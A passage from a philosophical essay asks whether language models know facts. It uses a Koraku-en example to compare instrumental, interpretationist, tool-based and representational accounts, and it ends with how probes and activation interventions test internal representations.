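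Yildirim and Paul contrast it with worldly knowledge. To have worldly knowledge of something, a system must grasp it by using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world. For example, people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball, because they can work out how the objects would move. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which was easier, and it answered correctly all ten times. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier.

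A ball is a sphere, so the change of words shouldn't matter to anyone who is thinking about the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the two phrases were, given the patterns of words in its training text. That would work for common phrases and fail for rarer ones. (GPT-4 is now several generations old. If a newer model gets both questions right, that shows the need for a harder pair of questions, and the distinction itself is unaffected.)

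Machine translation is their example of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge. Most of the progress in the field came from better statistics, not from programs that analyse what sentences mean. A system might translate "the garden is behind the castle" into Japanese using only patterns in how words and phrases go together in the two languages.

Worldly knowledge comes in degrees, though. A coarse world model is enough to predict that spilled water will run to the left, but predicting its path requires a much finer one. Detailed world models also take a lot of computation to run. Yildirim and Paul therefore expect language models to acquire about as much worldly knowledge as the common tasks in their training require, which may not be much in most realistic settings.

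This makes their concession smaller than it first appears. They write that instrumental knowledge counts as knowledge in the ordinary sense only if it includes some worldly content. So the chatbot's good record may show that it has instrumental knowledge of where Koraku-en is. But whether it knows this in the way a resident of Okayama does depends on whether it uses a world model, which its record alone doesn't show.

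### The television remote

Paul returned to the idea in 2026. Her argument starts from Robert Stalnaker's definition of knowledge as information used to guide action. A system can meet this definition without being able to give reasons for anything.

Paul next considers instruments, such as a television remote. People can reliably use a remote to put on the news without knowing how its signal reaches the television. Paul argues that a language model's instrument is next-word prediction. The model has absorbed a great deal of information from text, and it uses that information by predicting the next word.

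Paul keeps the truth condition from the traditional analysis of knowledge, but replaces belief with "instrumental belief" and justification with "proper use". Proper use has to exclude lucky successes. If you sit on the remote and the news you wanted happens to come on, you haven't used the remote properly. Similarly, if a developer set a chatbot to pick its next word almost at random and it correctly answered "Okayama", the answer would be true by luck.

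This view is close to reliabilism and shares its problem of how broadly to describe the process. For example, next-word prediction may be more reliable on questions about famous gardens than on questions about obscure ones.

It is also less clear who is using next-word prediction than who is using the remote, which has a user who wants to watch the news. If the user is the person typing the question, then the knowledge seems to be that person's and the model is a tool, which is roughly what Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson think. To say that the model itself knows, Paul needs the model to use next-word prediction as well as perform it. That isn't absurd, since people use their own eyes and memories. But people's eyes serve their purposes, and it is a further question whether a model has any purposes.

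Stalnaker's definition may also count too many things as having knowledge. A thermostat has information about the temperature of a room and uses it to guide the heating, yet Paul does not want to say it knows that the room is cold. The requirement of a wide range of abilities excludes the thermostat, because it can't be made to use its information for any other purpose, such as advising a visitor to keep her coat on. A chatbot can use the information that Koraku-en is in Okayama to answer a quiz question, plan a weekend or correct a guidebook. The difference is one of degree, and some cases will be hard to classify, such as a home-control system that also closes the blinds and warns the owner about frozen pipes. This isn't much of an objection, because any view of knowledge probably has borderline cases.

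### Treating a system as a believer

Interpretationism goes further, because it offers an account of belief itself. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. The paper traces this view to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for the method of predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it is rational and has beliefs and desires. You could in principle predict a chess program's next move by calculating what its circuits will do, but it is much quicker to suppose that the program wants to win and sees that its queen is under attack, and so will move the queen. Interpretationists hold that if this method works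 well enough over a wide enough range of positions, there is no further question about whether the program really has a view about its queen.

Lederman and Mahowald count an explanation of this kind as good only if it is simpler than the alternatives and predicts accurately across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining the fall by gravity, but it predicts much less. When a person buys a coffee, however, an explanation in terms of cell biology would be far more complicated than one that mentions wanting coffee, and it would not predict enough extra to make up for that.

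The computer scientist John McCarthy applied this approach to machines in 1979, and included knowledge among the states that people could legitimately ascribe to them. He thought such ascriptions were most useful for machines whose workings are hard to follow. They are easy to make for a thermostat, but there is little point, since its mechanism is simple enough to describe directly. McCarthy's approach therefore includes the thermostat, whereas Paul's requirement is meant to exclude it.

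### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald's argument starts from a rival view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare only because the original was.

Lederman and Mahowald show that a model doesn't refute this view by writing a sentence that nobody has written before. A simple program could take a sentence and replace any name in it with another name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful. The program needs no beliefs to do this, because the words and the grammar come from people. Lederman and Mahowald think that most of what a large language model writes could get its meaning in a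 similar way, because the model learns both its words and the patterns that make text intelligible from human text.

New names are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. It's unlikely that anyone called him Marion Starlight in the training text for the model to copy. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also helps to predict what the model would say if asked how Starlight died.

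A defender of bibliotechnism could look for human intentions elsewhere. The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has ever thought about, and perhaps a model's developers intend something similar. But if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model could produce a name that referred to Robespierre. The intention might instead be the user's, but if someone fed the model random prompts that happened to include this one, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think the best option is to appeal to the reader, who takes the name to refer to the person described. But a reader could also find meaning in marks the wind had made in sand.

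They conclude that anyone who takes interpretationism at all seriously should become more confident that models have beliefs, though they don't claim to have proved it. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 0.3. You think that if it is true, the new names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8, and that if it is false, the probability stays at 0.1. Your overall probability then rises from 0.22 to 0.31. Someone certain that interpretationism is false would have no reason to change their mind on this basis.

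The evidence was thin, since it came mainly from one conversation. In a second and stronger example, a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and asked what would follow. The argument is also about belief, and a belief must be true to count as knowledge. GPT-4 wrote that Starlight, meaning Robespierre, had written a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate. The best-known such pamphlet was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution. The model may have had a false belief about Robespierre, or it may have had a lesser pamphlet in mind. An interpretationist would have to ask it more questions to find out.

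Paul finds interpretationism too coarse. "It knows that balancing a ball on a box is easier" is a good explanation of GPT-4's answer to the question about the ball and the box, and of a person's answer too. But Paul wants to distinguish an answer that comes from skilful word prediction from one that comes from a grasp of how objects move. An interpretationist can reply that GPT-4's answers about the sphere and the cube already reveal the difference, so there was no need to look inside the system. This reply works when the difference shows up in behaviour. If two systems would give the same answers to every possible question, but only one used a world model, an interpretationist must treat them alike, whereas Paul can say that only the one with the world model has worldly knowledge.

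### From answering a question to knowing the answer

Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) defends the stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't derive this from interpretationism, and they say their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism (the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles) either. Their argument starts from things that anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when you ask it what the capital of France is. They then add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another. If answering a question involves knowing the answer, and knowing something involves believing it, then a chatbot that answers questions has knowledge and beliefs.

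Sceptics can resist at the start, by saying that ChatGPT "understands" questions only in the loose sense in which a satnav "thinks" you are on the road next to the one you are driving on. Cappelen and Dever deny that such reports are metaphor, loose talk or pretence. But the step from answering to knowing also needs care. A quiz contestant can answer a question by guessing, and the answer may be right. Even Radford, who thought that Albert knew when Queen Elizabeth died, didn't rest this on one correct answer. The assumption is more plausible if it covers only answers that the speaker puts forward as true and not as a guess, but then one has to show that chatbots do this, and their confident tone isn't enough to show it. (Cappelen and Dever also argue that chatbots have evidence for what they believe, which is a separate matter.)

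Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive when they criticise other people's arguments. They point out that a language model can predict text without being just autocomplete (the phone feature that suggests the next word), as sceptics often say it is. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he is not just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is valuable even though it is made of dyed cotton and linen. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does, but nobody has shown this. If the sceptic leaves understanding and answering questions out of "everything a model does", they have assumed what they set out to prove.

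They also argue that a model's mistakes don't show that it has no mind. Children make things up and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to deny that humans have minds just because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

This is right about minds, but a mistake can still be evidence that a system lacks a particular piece of knowledge. GPT-4's answers about the sphere and the cube are good evidence that it didn't know which of the two is easier to balance, even though they don't show that it has no beliefs. They also cast some doubt on what it knew when it gave the right answer about the ball.

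Inconsistency is a more general problem for anyone who relies on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to explain what the model does by a settled set of beliefs and goals. They consider two responses. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. The chatbot might then know in one conversation where Koraku-en is, and not know it in another. The other is to say that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The model could then have stable beliefs, but its answers would be a poorer guide to them, which would weaken the behavioural case for crediting it with knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is inconclusive, and that the question may be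 easier to settle on views that require internal representations, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known objection to relying on behaviour is Block's argument, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He rejects the idea that a system is intelligent as long as it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He accepts, though, that intelligent beings need not work as humans do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked on different principles.

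Block's counterexample is a machine that has this capacity and nothing else. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes the machine in detail. Programmers list conversations, each up to an hour long, in which one party always sounds like a sensible person. The list covers everything the other party might type. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with that remark and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

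The list would be extremely long. McDermott limits each remark to 500 characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible remarks of that length for the opening line alone. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Suppose someone asks this machine where Koraku-en is. It finds the question, prints "In Okayama", and handles every follow-up question as well as a tour guide would. An interpretationist seems bound to say that it knows where the garden is, because we can predict its answers very well by crediting it with this knowledge, and the other way to predict them is to search through more entries than there are atoms. Some would accept this conclusion. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who thought that if a robot behaved like a speaker of a language, we would have as much right to attribute implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning to it as to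 a human speaker, even if its mechanism was entirely different.

An interpretationist who doesn't want to credit the machine with knowledge could say that the programmers' knowledge explains its answers better. Someone knew where Koraku-en was and wrote it down, as a guidebook writer does. This is plausible for the machine Block describes, but it fails for a table that no person wrote, and McDermott argues that there could be one. Suppose scientists had a computer program that modelled a human mind. Other programs could automatically transform it into a table of replies by working out in advance what it would say to every possible remark. McDermott thinks that anyone who credits the original program with intelligence should credit the table with it too. He thinks people go wrong by looking only at the simple part that does the searching and forgetting the table.

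McDermott's argument makes it hard to dismiss the table as a mere trick, but it is less convincing for knowledge of a particular fact. The original program might have one state that stands for the garden's being in Okayama, so that changing this state would affect its replies about the garden, the train it recommends and the sights it suggests nearby. In the table, changing one entry to "In Kyoto" would leave countless others as they were. Nothing in the table seems to stand for the garden's location and explain all these replies. On an explanatory account, this is a reason to deny that the table knows where the garden is, even if the original program did.

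Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot offer a more modest reply on behalf of Alan Turing, who proposed that a machine's conversation could show that it thinks. They point out that the table is too big to exist or to search, and argue that Turing was only making a claim about the actual world. An interpretationist could likewise say that, in the actual world, anything that answers so well will know a great deal. This is sensible, but it makes good behaviour evidence of knowledge rather than what knowledge consists in.

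The table is also a problem for the account of instrumental knowledge. Paul's way of excluding the thermostat doesn't exclude the table, which can deal with any topic. Yildirim and Paul could say that the table doesn't infer what task it has been set, whereas they think language models do. This may be a good reason to exclude it, but it is a claim about the table's internal workings. They could instead accept that the table has instrumental knowledge and deny that it has worldly knowledge. This is a smaller concession for them than for an interpretationist, because they never said that instrumental knowledge was the ordinary kind.

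The objection would apply directly to language models if they were lookup tables. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that they aren't, at least not always. Language models can handle cases they haven't seen, whereas a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on games of every kind, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

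In another experiment, researchers gave a model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with the names of the colours, and then asked it to name new ones. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. The researchers then shifted all the names systematically, so that each code had the wrong name but the relations between the colours were preserved. The model scored 36% with the shifted names, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the names at random. It probably didn't recall the shifted pairings from its training text, because they are unlikely to have appeared there.

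Some sceptics reply that models use a looser sort of lookup table, which groups similar inputs together. A translation program that had never seen "kitty" could match it to "kitten", because the two words share pairs of letters, and give the French for "kitten". Yetman answers that such a program still uses representations, because it compares the word with stored representations of features of words. That seems right, but a representation of pairs of letters is not a representation of cats. Yetman leaves open whether models represent the wider world or only features of text.

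### What an instrumental belief amounts to

The simplest possibility for what Paul means by instrumental belief is that a chatbot instrumentally believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama if it tends to say so when asked. Her conditions would then require only that the answer is true, that the chatbot tends to give it, and that it does so through the proper use of next-word prediction. This is a stricter version of the weakest sense of "knows", in which a system knows whatever it answers correctly.

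Such a belief couldn't explain the answer. According to Block, Gilbert Ryle held that brittleness is merely the fact that something breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Likewise, saying that the chatbot answered "Okayama" because it was disposed to would add almost nothing to the observation that it gave that answer. Nothing would stop the chatbot from having contradictory beliefs, either. If it answers "Okayama" to one wording of the question and "Kyoto" to another, it has both dispositions, so it would count as knowing that the garden is in Okayama while also believing that the garden is in Kyoto. People sometimes have contradictory beliefs too, but in their case we think something has gone wrong.

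Stalnaker's own account of belief is more demanding. In a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, he explains belief partly in terms of desire. On his account, someone who believes that the garden is in Okayama is disposed to act in ways that would get them what they want if the garden were there and their other beliefs were true. A chatbot with this disposition would answer "Okayama", but it would also book the train there, warn a user who was heading for Korakuen Station in Tokyo, and suggest a visit to the castle next door. This disposition is a much better candidate for information that guides action than a disposition only to give the answer.

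But this account attributes beliefs and desires together, so Paul would have to say what the chatbot wants. Perhaps it wants to get the user to the garden. That description requires its behaviour to be stable enough across conversations, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is unsettled whether it is. Paul would also need to explain why the same disposition covers answers, bookings and warnings. The chatbot doesn't store a separate response for each occasion, so something inside it presumably keeps its responses consistent, and the obvious candidate is a state that represents where the garden is.

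## The view that models are tools and know nothing

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to know anything, whatever goes on inside it. They would deny that a chatbot knows where the garden is even if researchers found a state inside it that represents the garden's location.

Proponents of this view can point to many things that carry information without knowing it. You can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, as Hofweber and colleagues note, but the snow knows nothing about the wildlife. The tracks are well grounded, since a fox made them and they wouldn't be there if it had taken another path. But the snow doesn't use them, just as dictionaries and maps don't use the information they contain.

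Everyone in this debate accepts these examples. Yildirim and Paul don't think that maps know things, and interpretationists can explain everything a map does without attributing beliefs to it. They disagree about whether a chatbot resembles a map in the respect that matters for knowledge, and people who think it does disagree about which respect matters.

### Our tasks and the model's

In their letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) reply to Yildirim and Paul. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. The map isn't ignorant either, because only something that could know can be ignorant. (Hofweber and colleagues similarly argue that a toaster isn't irrational, because the standards of rationality don't apply to it.) According to the letter, a language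 model is also a tool that performs our tasks and none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

But being a tool for someone else's purposes doesn't rule out knowing things. People train guide dogs to serve human purposes, and a guide dog knows where the kerb is. Observatories once employed clerks to calculate tables that others had ordered, and those clerks knew arithmetic. Goddu and colleagues could answer that dogs and clerks also have lives and needs of their own. If so, their argument depends on the chatbot having no such life, and calling it a tool adds nothing.

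The letter also argues that a model of something can't turn into the thing it models. This holds for storms, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but not for pocket calculators, since a program that simulates one really does add numbers. The letter assumes that knowing is more like a storm than like adding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) complain in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that sceptics often call models "just" next-token predictors without saying which critical capacity the models lack. Goddu and colleagues avoid this fault by naming two, causal understanding and agency.

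### Predicting the lights

Psychologists used the term "instrumental knowledge" before Yildirim and Paul adopted it. In their sense, an animal has instrumental knowledge when it learns that its own action brings about a result, for example that pressing a lever produces food. Goddu and colleagues object to using the term for a system that only predicts what comes next, because they think no amount of prediction could give it the idea of *making* something happen.

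In one thought experiment, lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, over and over. After a while you can predict that green will follow red, but you still might not know that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or what would change it.

One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same sequence. A timer might switch on each lamp in turn, or each lamp might trigger the next as it goes out. Either way, the probability that yellow follows green is 1, and you couldn't work out which mechanism is at work by watching, even for a year. But you could find out by removing the green bulb, because yellow would then come on with probability 1 if there is a timer and 0 if each lamp triggers the next.

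This is a good argument that prediction and causal knowledge are different. But someone watching the lights may well know that the next one will be green, and the location of Koraku-en isn't a causal matter. So even if language models can't acquire causal knowledge, it doesn't follow that they know nothing.

A model trained on text is also probably not in the same position as someone watching the lights. Text includes reports of what happened when people interfered with things, such as an engineer's note that the lights stopped when she disconnected the timer. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from such reports, not by running a trial. Goddu and colleagues say that the concept of a cause develops from experience of people's goal-directed actions, and they could reply that people understand the reports only because they already have that concept. Even if children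 do get the concept this way, it doesn't follow that there is no other way to get it.

Yildirim and Paul admitted in their original article that it takes "a leap of faith" to think that language models recover causal models of the world. They thought the leap was realistic because of the model trained on Othello moves. Researchers could read the whole board from its activations, and when they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This is some evidence that learning to predict can produce more than a list of what tends to follow what.

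Yildirim and Paul were careful about how far the result extends. The training set had more than a million examples from one small game, and every square had its own token, whereas ordinary text describes a far larger world much less neatly. Goddu and colleagues could add that only the researchers intervened, since the model never moved a disc to see what would happen.

Paul's later comparison with a television remote works only if a model can use things. Goddu and colleagues deny this at the end of their letter, where they write that models "do not really do anything at all", aren't agents, and so can't know anything.

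### Knowledge that doesn't guide the conversation

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues for a narrower view, that chatbots do not use their knowledge as a basis for how they behave in a conversation. He is willing to say that they have knowledge, in roughly the sense that books contain it, because otherwise it would be hard to make sense of talking to them.

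Broersen's standard comes from an older kind of AI program, the knowledge-based system. Programmers gave such a system explicit facts about its surroundings, and it used them to choose what to do. With different facts, it would probably have behaved differently. This is close to the last question of the explanatory test, so on an explanatory account his "disconnect" would be a reason to deny that chatbots know anything.

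His main example is chess. If you ask a chatbot for the rules, it will state them perfectly, including obscure ones many amateurs have never heard of. But if you play a game with it, it may make an illegal move after a number of good ones. Similarly, it might tell you which opening works best against a certain famous player, but if you then say you are that player and start a game, it may not choose that opening.

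Another possible explanation for the illegal moves is that the chatbot failed to keep track of where the pieces were. People who play without looking at a board sometimes lose track of the position and try something illegal, even though they know the rules well. One could check this by giving the chatbot a full description of the board before each move. If the illegal moves mostly stopped, the trouble was probably with tracking the position. If they continued, Broersen's explanation would be more plausible.

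Broersen also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on how well any particular chatbot plays. If a model were trained on texts that get the rules of chess badly wrong but record games in which every move is legal, it would learn both patterns. It would state false rules but play by the true ones, and nothing in its training would signal a conflict. Broersen infers that what a chatbot says about chess and how it plays are independent. In actual chatbots they usually agree, but he thinks this is only because the people who wrote the training text knew the rules and followed them. More training would make the agreement closer without making one depend on the other.

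Broersen did not train such a model. Even if it turned out as he expects, his argument would show only that next-token prediction doesn't *guarantee* a connection between what a model says and what it does. He needs to show the much stronger claim that next-token prediction *prevents* a connection. Many English speakers recite "i before e except after c" and still spell "weird" correctly. Their spelling of that word doesn't depend on the rule they state, but it doesn't follow that they never use anything they know when they write.

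We also have reason to expect ordinary training to differ from training on contradictory texts. Yildirim and Paul note that a model has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress what it learns. It could save space by storing one account of how bishops move and using it for both the rulebooks and the recorded games, but only if the two agree. So Broersen's imaginary model, whose rulebooks and games disagree, is where we should least expect a connection between what a model learns from each. Ordinary training might still produce two separate sets of patterns, but researchers can check whether it does.

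In a footnote, Broersen concedes that stated knowledge does affect a chatbot's behaviour through one mechanism, the instructions that developers put in the prompt. He thinks this just creates more opportunities for disconnects, because the chatbot obeys only to the extent that it has learned patterns of obedience.

The concession seems to damage Broersen's argument more than he allows. A chatbot's own words also become part of the text that it continues. Suppose it writes "Koraku-en is in Okayama, so I need a train to Okayama" and then books the ticket. If someone changed "Okayama" to "Kyoto" in that sentence before the chatbot continued, it might well book a train to Kyoto. In that case, its statement was a basis for the booking. On other occasions it may ignore what it has written, so each case has to be checked, but Broersen claimed that a chatbot's statements are *never* a basis for what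 it does next. The chatbot's reliance on learned patterns is no objection, since people also have to learn to act on what they know.

Broersen expects the reply that people don't always act on their knowledge either. He answers that someone who notices such a contradiction will give reasons or excuses and then change either what they say or what they do, whereas a chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to, and may repeat the mistake in its next answer. This is a fair complaint about chatbots that behave this way, and it shows that they are bad at repairing inconsistencies. They could still act on what they know much of the time.

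### Whether knowing requires experience

One might also argue that chatbots know nothing because they aren't conscious. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that the traditional analysis of knowledge doesn't support this, since none of its conditions mentions phenomenal experience (there being something it is like to be the knower). Anyone who accepts the analysis therefore has to accept that an AI system without experience could know things, and so could a philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that functions just as a person does but feels nothing. People who find this unacceptable have to change the analysis.

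This doesn't show that any chatbot knows anything, because a chatbot might lack beliefs, or justified ones, for other reasons. Someone might also argue that one of the traditional conditions for knowledge implicitly requires experience. The truth condition doesn't, since the garden's location doesn't depend on anyone's experience. Belief seems more plausible, but people still believe and know things during dreamless sleep. A sleeper can wake up and bring the garden's location to mind, so perhaps belief requires being able to become conscious of what one believes. Then we need an argument for why that ability matters, since a system without it could give the same directions for the same reasons.

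If a lack of experience keeps models from knowing things, it most likely does so by depriving them of justification. If your evidence that there is a barn ahead is how things look to you, a system without visual experience lacks that evidence. A reliabilist would reject this account of justification, and even those who accept it can apply it only to some knowledge. Someone who knows where Koraku-en is but has forgotten being taught it has no such experience to rely on.

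The question makes a large practical difference because few experts think current systems are conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 82% rejected, or leaned against, the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3% accepted it or leaned towards it. In a more recent survey of AI researchers, also cited there, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance for 2034. So if knowing required experience, most of these respondents should say that chatbots know nothing, however well they do on every other test.

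### Which premises evidence could overturn

Researchers can test whether anything a chatbot says or stores affects what it does. They can also test whether training on text ever produces causal knowledge. For instance, they could describe an invented machine to a model, report what happened when someone removed certain parts, and ask what would happen if someone removed others. If the model did well on many such machines, that would be evidence against the view that it can only continue familiar sequences.

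Goddu and colleagues might not accept that as evidence. They could say that a system that has never acted doesn't grasp what it is to make something happen, however many of these questions it answers correctly. The experiment couldn't then refute their view, but only because the view would have become a claim about what "grasp" means. They would then need to explain why someone who has never removed a part, but can work out what removing it will do, doesn't know what it will do.

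The claim that knowledge requires experience is also conceptual. Better experiments might show whether a system has experiences, but not whether it needs them to know where a garden is.

The argument from agency combines both kinds of premise: only agents can know things, and language models aren't agents. How plausible each premise is depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, it's fairly plausible that only agents know things, since explanatory accounts also connect knowledge with action. But whether an AI system is an agent in this sense is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. If an agent has to be a living thing with needs of its own, chatbots clearly aren't agents, but it's much less clear that only agents in this sense can know where a garden is.

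### Agents with tools

AI companies now give models tools and set them long tasks. Suppose a user asks a model to arrange a day at Koraku-en. The model writes a request to a booking site, and a program sends it and returns the site's reply. The first train is full, so the model tries a later one. The confirmation then shows the wrong date, so the model cancels the ticket and books again.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models do nothing. A defender could say that the model only produces text and the surrounding program sends the requests, but people also act through other things. Someone who books a train by telephone only produces sounds, and they still book the train.

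Tools also weaken the argument about prediction. A model that can send commands to a traffic light's control box could switch off the timer and find out what happens to the lights. Developers also train some models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, so the results of a model's own actions change its weights. This is at least roughly similar to an animal learning to press a lever for food, which Goddu and colleagues count as real instrumental knowledge. It is unclear whether this training gives models an understanding of cause and effect. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* discusses how memory, tools and action affect a model's cognitive status mostly in theoretical terms, because there is still little evidence.

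The best remaining defence of the tool view is that the model's goals are still ours. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals and act with some autonomy, but whose objectives come from the people who design and use it. They think there is no strong evidence that current systems have agency in any richer sense. The user wanted to see the garden, and the developers wanted a product that books the right trains. If the ticket is wrong, the user misses the visit, but the model loses nothing.

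This description seems right for the garden trip, though it would fit less well if a system pursued something that neither its user nor its developers wanted. It is harder to show that a system knows nothing because its goals are ours. A taxi driver adopts her passenger's destination as her goal, and she knows the way there regardless of who chose it. She also has her own goals, such as earning a living, but it's not obvious how they help her know which road leads to the station.

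Hyman's account of knowledge gives some support to the view that models know nothing. On his account, knowing a fact means being able to have it as one's reason for doing something. Perhaps only a being that cares about some outcome can have reasons, in which case only such a being can know things. On Shea's account, however, a system can have tasks, and can represent things correctly or incorrectly, whether or not it cares about the outcome. Someone who wants to deny knowledge to every tool-using model needs a reason to prefer the first view.

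Denying that models know anything also has the awkward consequence that a model can book the right train when nobody involved in the booking knows where the destination is. Goddu and colleagues say that knowledge belongs to a tool's creator and user, as when a traveller learns the way from a map before she sets off. But the user who asked for a day at Koraku-en may have no idea where the garden is, and the developers may never have heard of it. The people who wrote about the garden knew, but they had no part in the booking. Goddu and colleagues could accept this consequence, since a lift reaches the right floor without knowing anything. But a passenger chooses the lift's floor, and nobody told the model which city to book. If the model didn't look the garden up, it got "Okayama" from its own weights.

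## Whether a model represents a fact and uses the representation

If a model gets "Okayama" from its own weights, something in those weights makes "Okayama" more likely than "Kyoto" when the text is about Koraku-en. This could be an internal state that represents the garden's location, or many separate word associations, one for each way of asking. Researchers who have the model's weights can investigate which it is. They can record every activation while the model answers, change any of them and run the same question again, which nobody can do with a person.

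### Reading information from activations

The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To build one that separates true statements from false ones, they run the model on many statements they have already labelled, and record its activations at one layer for each. These activations form a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns the list into a probability that the statement is true:

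p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w · h is the sum of each number times its weight. Training adjusts w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 2.5, so p is about 0.92. A statement with activations (0.2, 1.4) scores −1, so p is about 0.27. In a real model h may have thousands of numbers, but w still defines a single direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

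The probe never receives the statement itself, so if it does well on new statements, the activations must contain information about which ones are true. The model may not use this information, however. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation: the state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format the system could use, and the system actually uses it.

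A system may contain information that is hard to extract, or information that is easy to extract but that the system doesn't use. The signals that leave the retina, for example, carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple formula could extract it. A rat looking for food in a maze might have a brain state from which one could easily read the texture of the walls, even though texture doesn't affect anything the rat does. Similarly, a linear probe can show that a model has information in a convenient format, but the model may not use that information.

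A probe's high score can also reflect what anyone could guess from the wording. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that probes could read the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. But the spelling of a place's name can partly reveal its location. Okayama and Wakayama, for example, look alike partly because both names are Japanese. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained predictors on only short combinations of letters from the names, and for places around the world, these predictors accounted for 61% of the variation in the coordinates.

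Garg calls this score the floor, and judges a probe by how much of the remaining distance it covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. With a ceiling of 1, a probe that scored 0.88 would recover 0.27 of the available 0.39, or about 69%. The published probes recovered between 63% and 77%, so Llama-2 seems to have geographical information that the spelling doesn't supply. Within New York City, the letters alone scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 on a small model and 0.36 on a large one. We can't tell from these scores whether the probes found a map of the city or only the borough names and numbers in the text.

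### Changing a state to see what depends on it

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers intervene by changing the model's activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. In a simplified example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model is processing a board game, and one number in its activations is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. If someone changes the 1 to −1 and the model continues the game as if the square were white, the model relies on that number to keep track of the square. In practice many numbers carry the information together, so researchers often add a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations h, which gives h′ = h + γw, where γ sets the strength of the change.

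When a model's activations are changed, its new behaviour has to fit what the altered state is supposed to represent. Almost any large change will affect what the model writes, perhaps turning it into gibberish, so an effect alone doesn't show that the state was about a square on a board. Yetman's account of representation includes this requirement. It says that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but if you could only use it to soak up spilled milk, you couldn't exploit that information.

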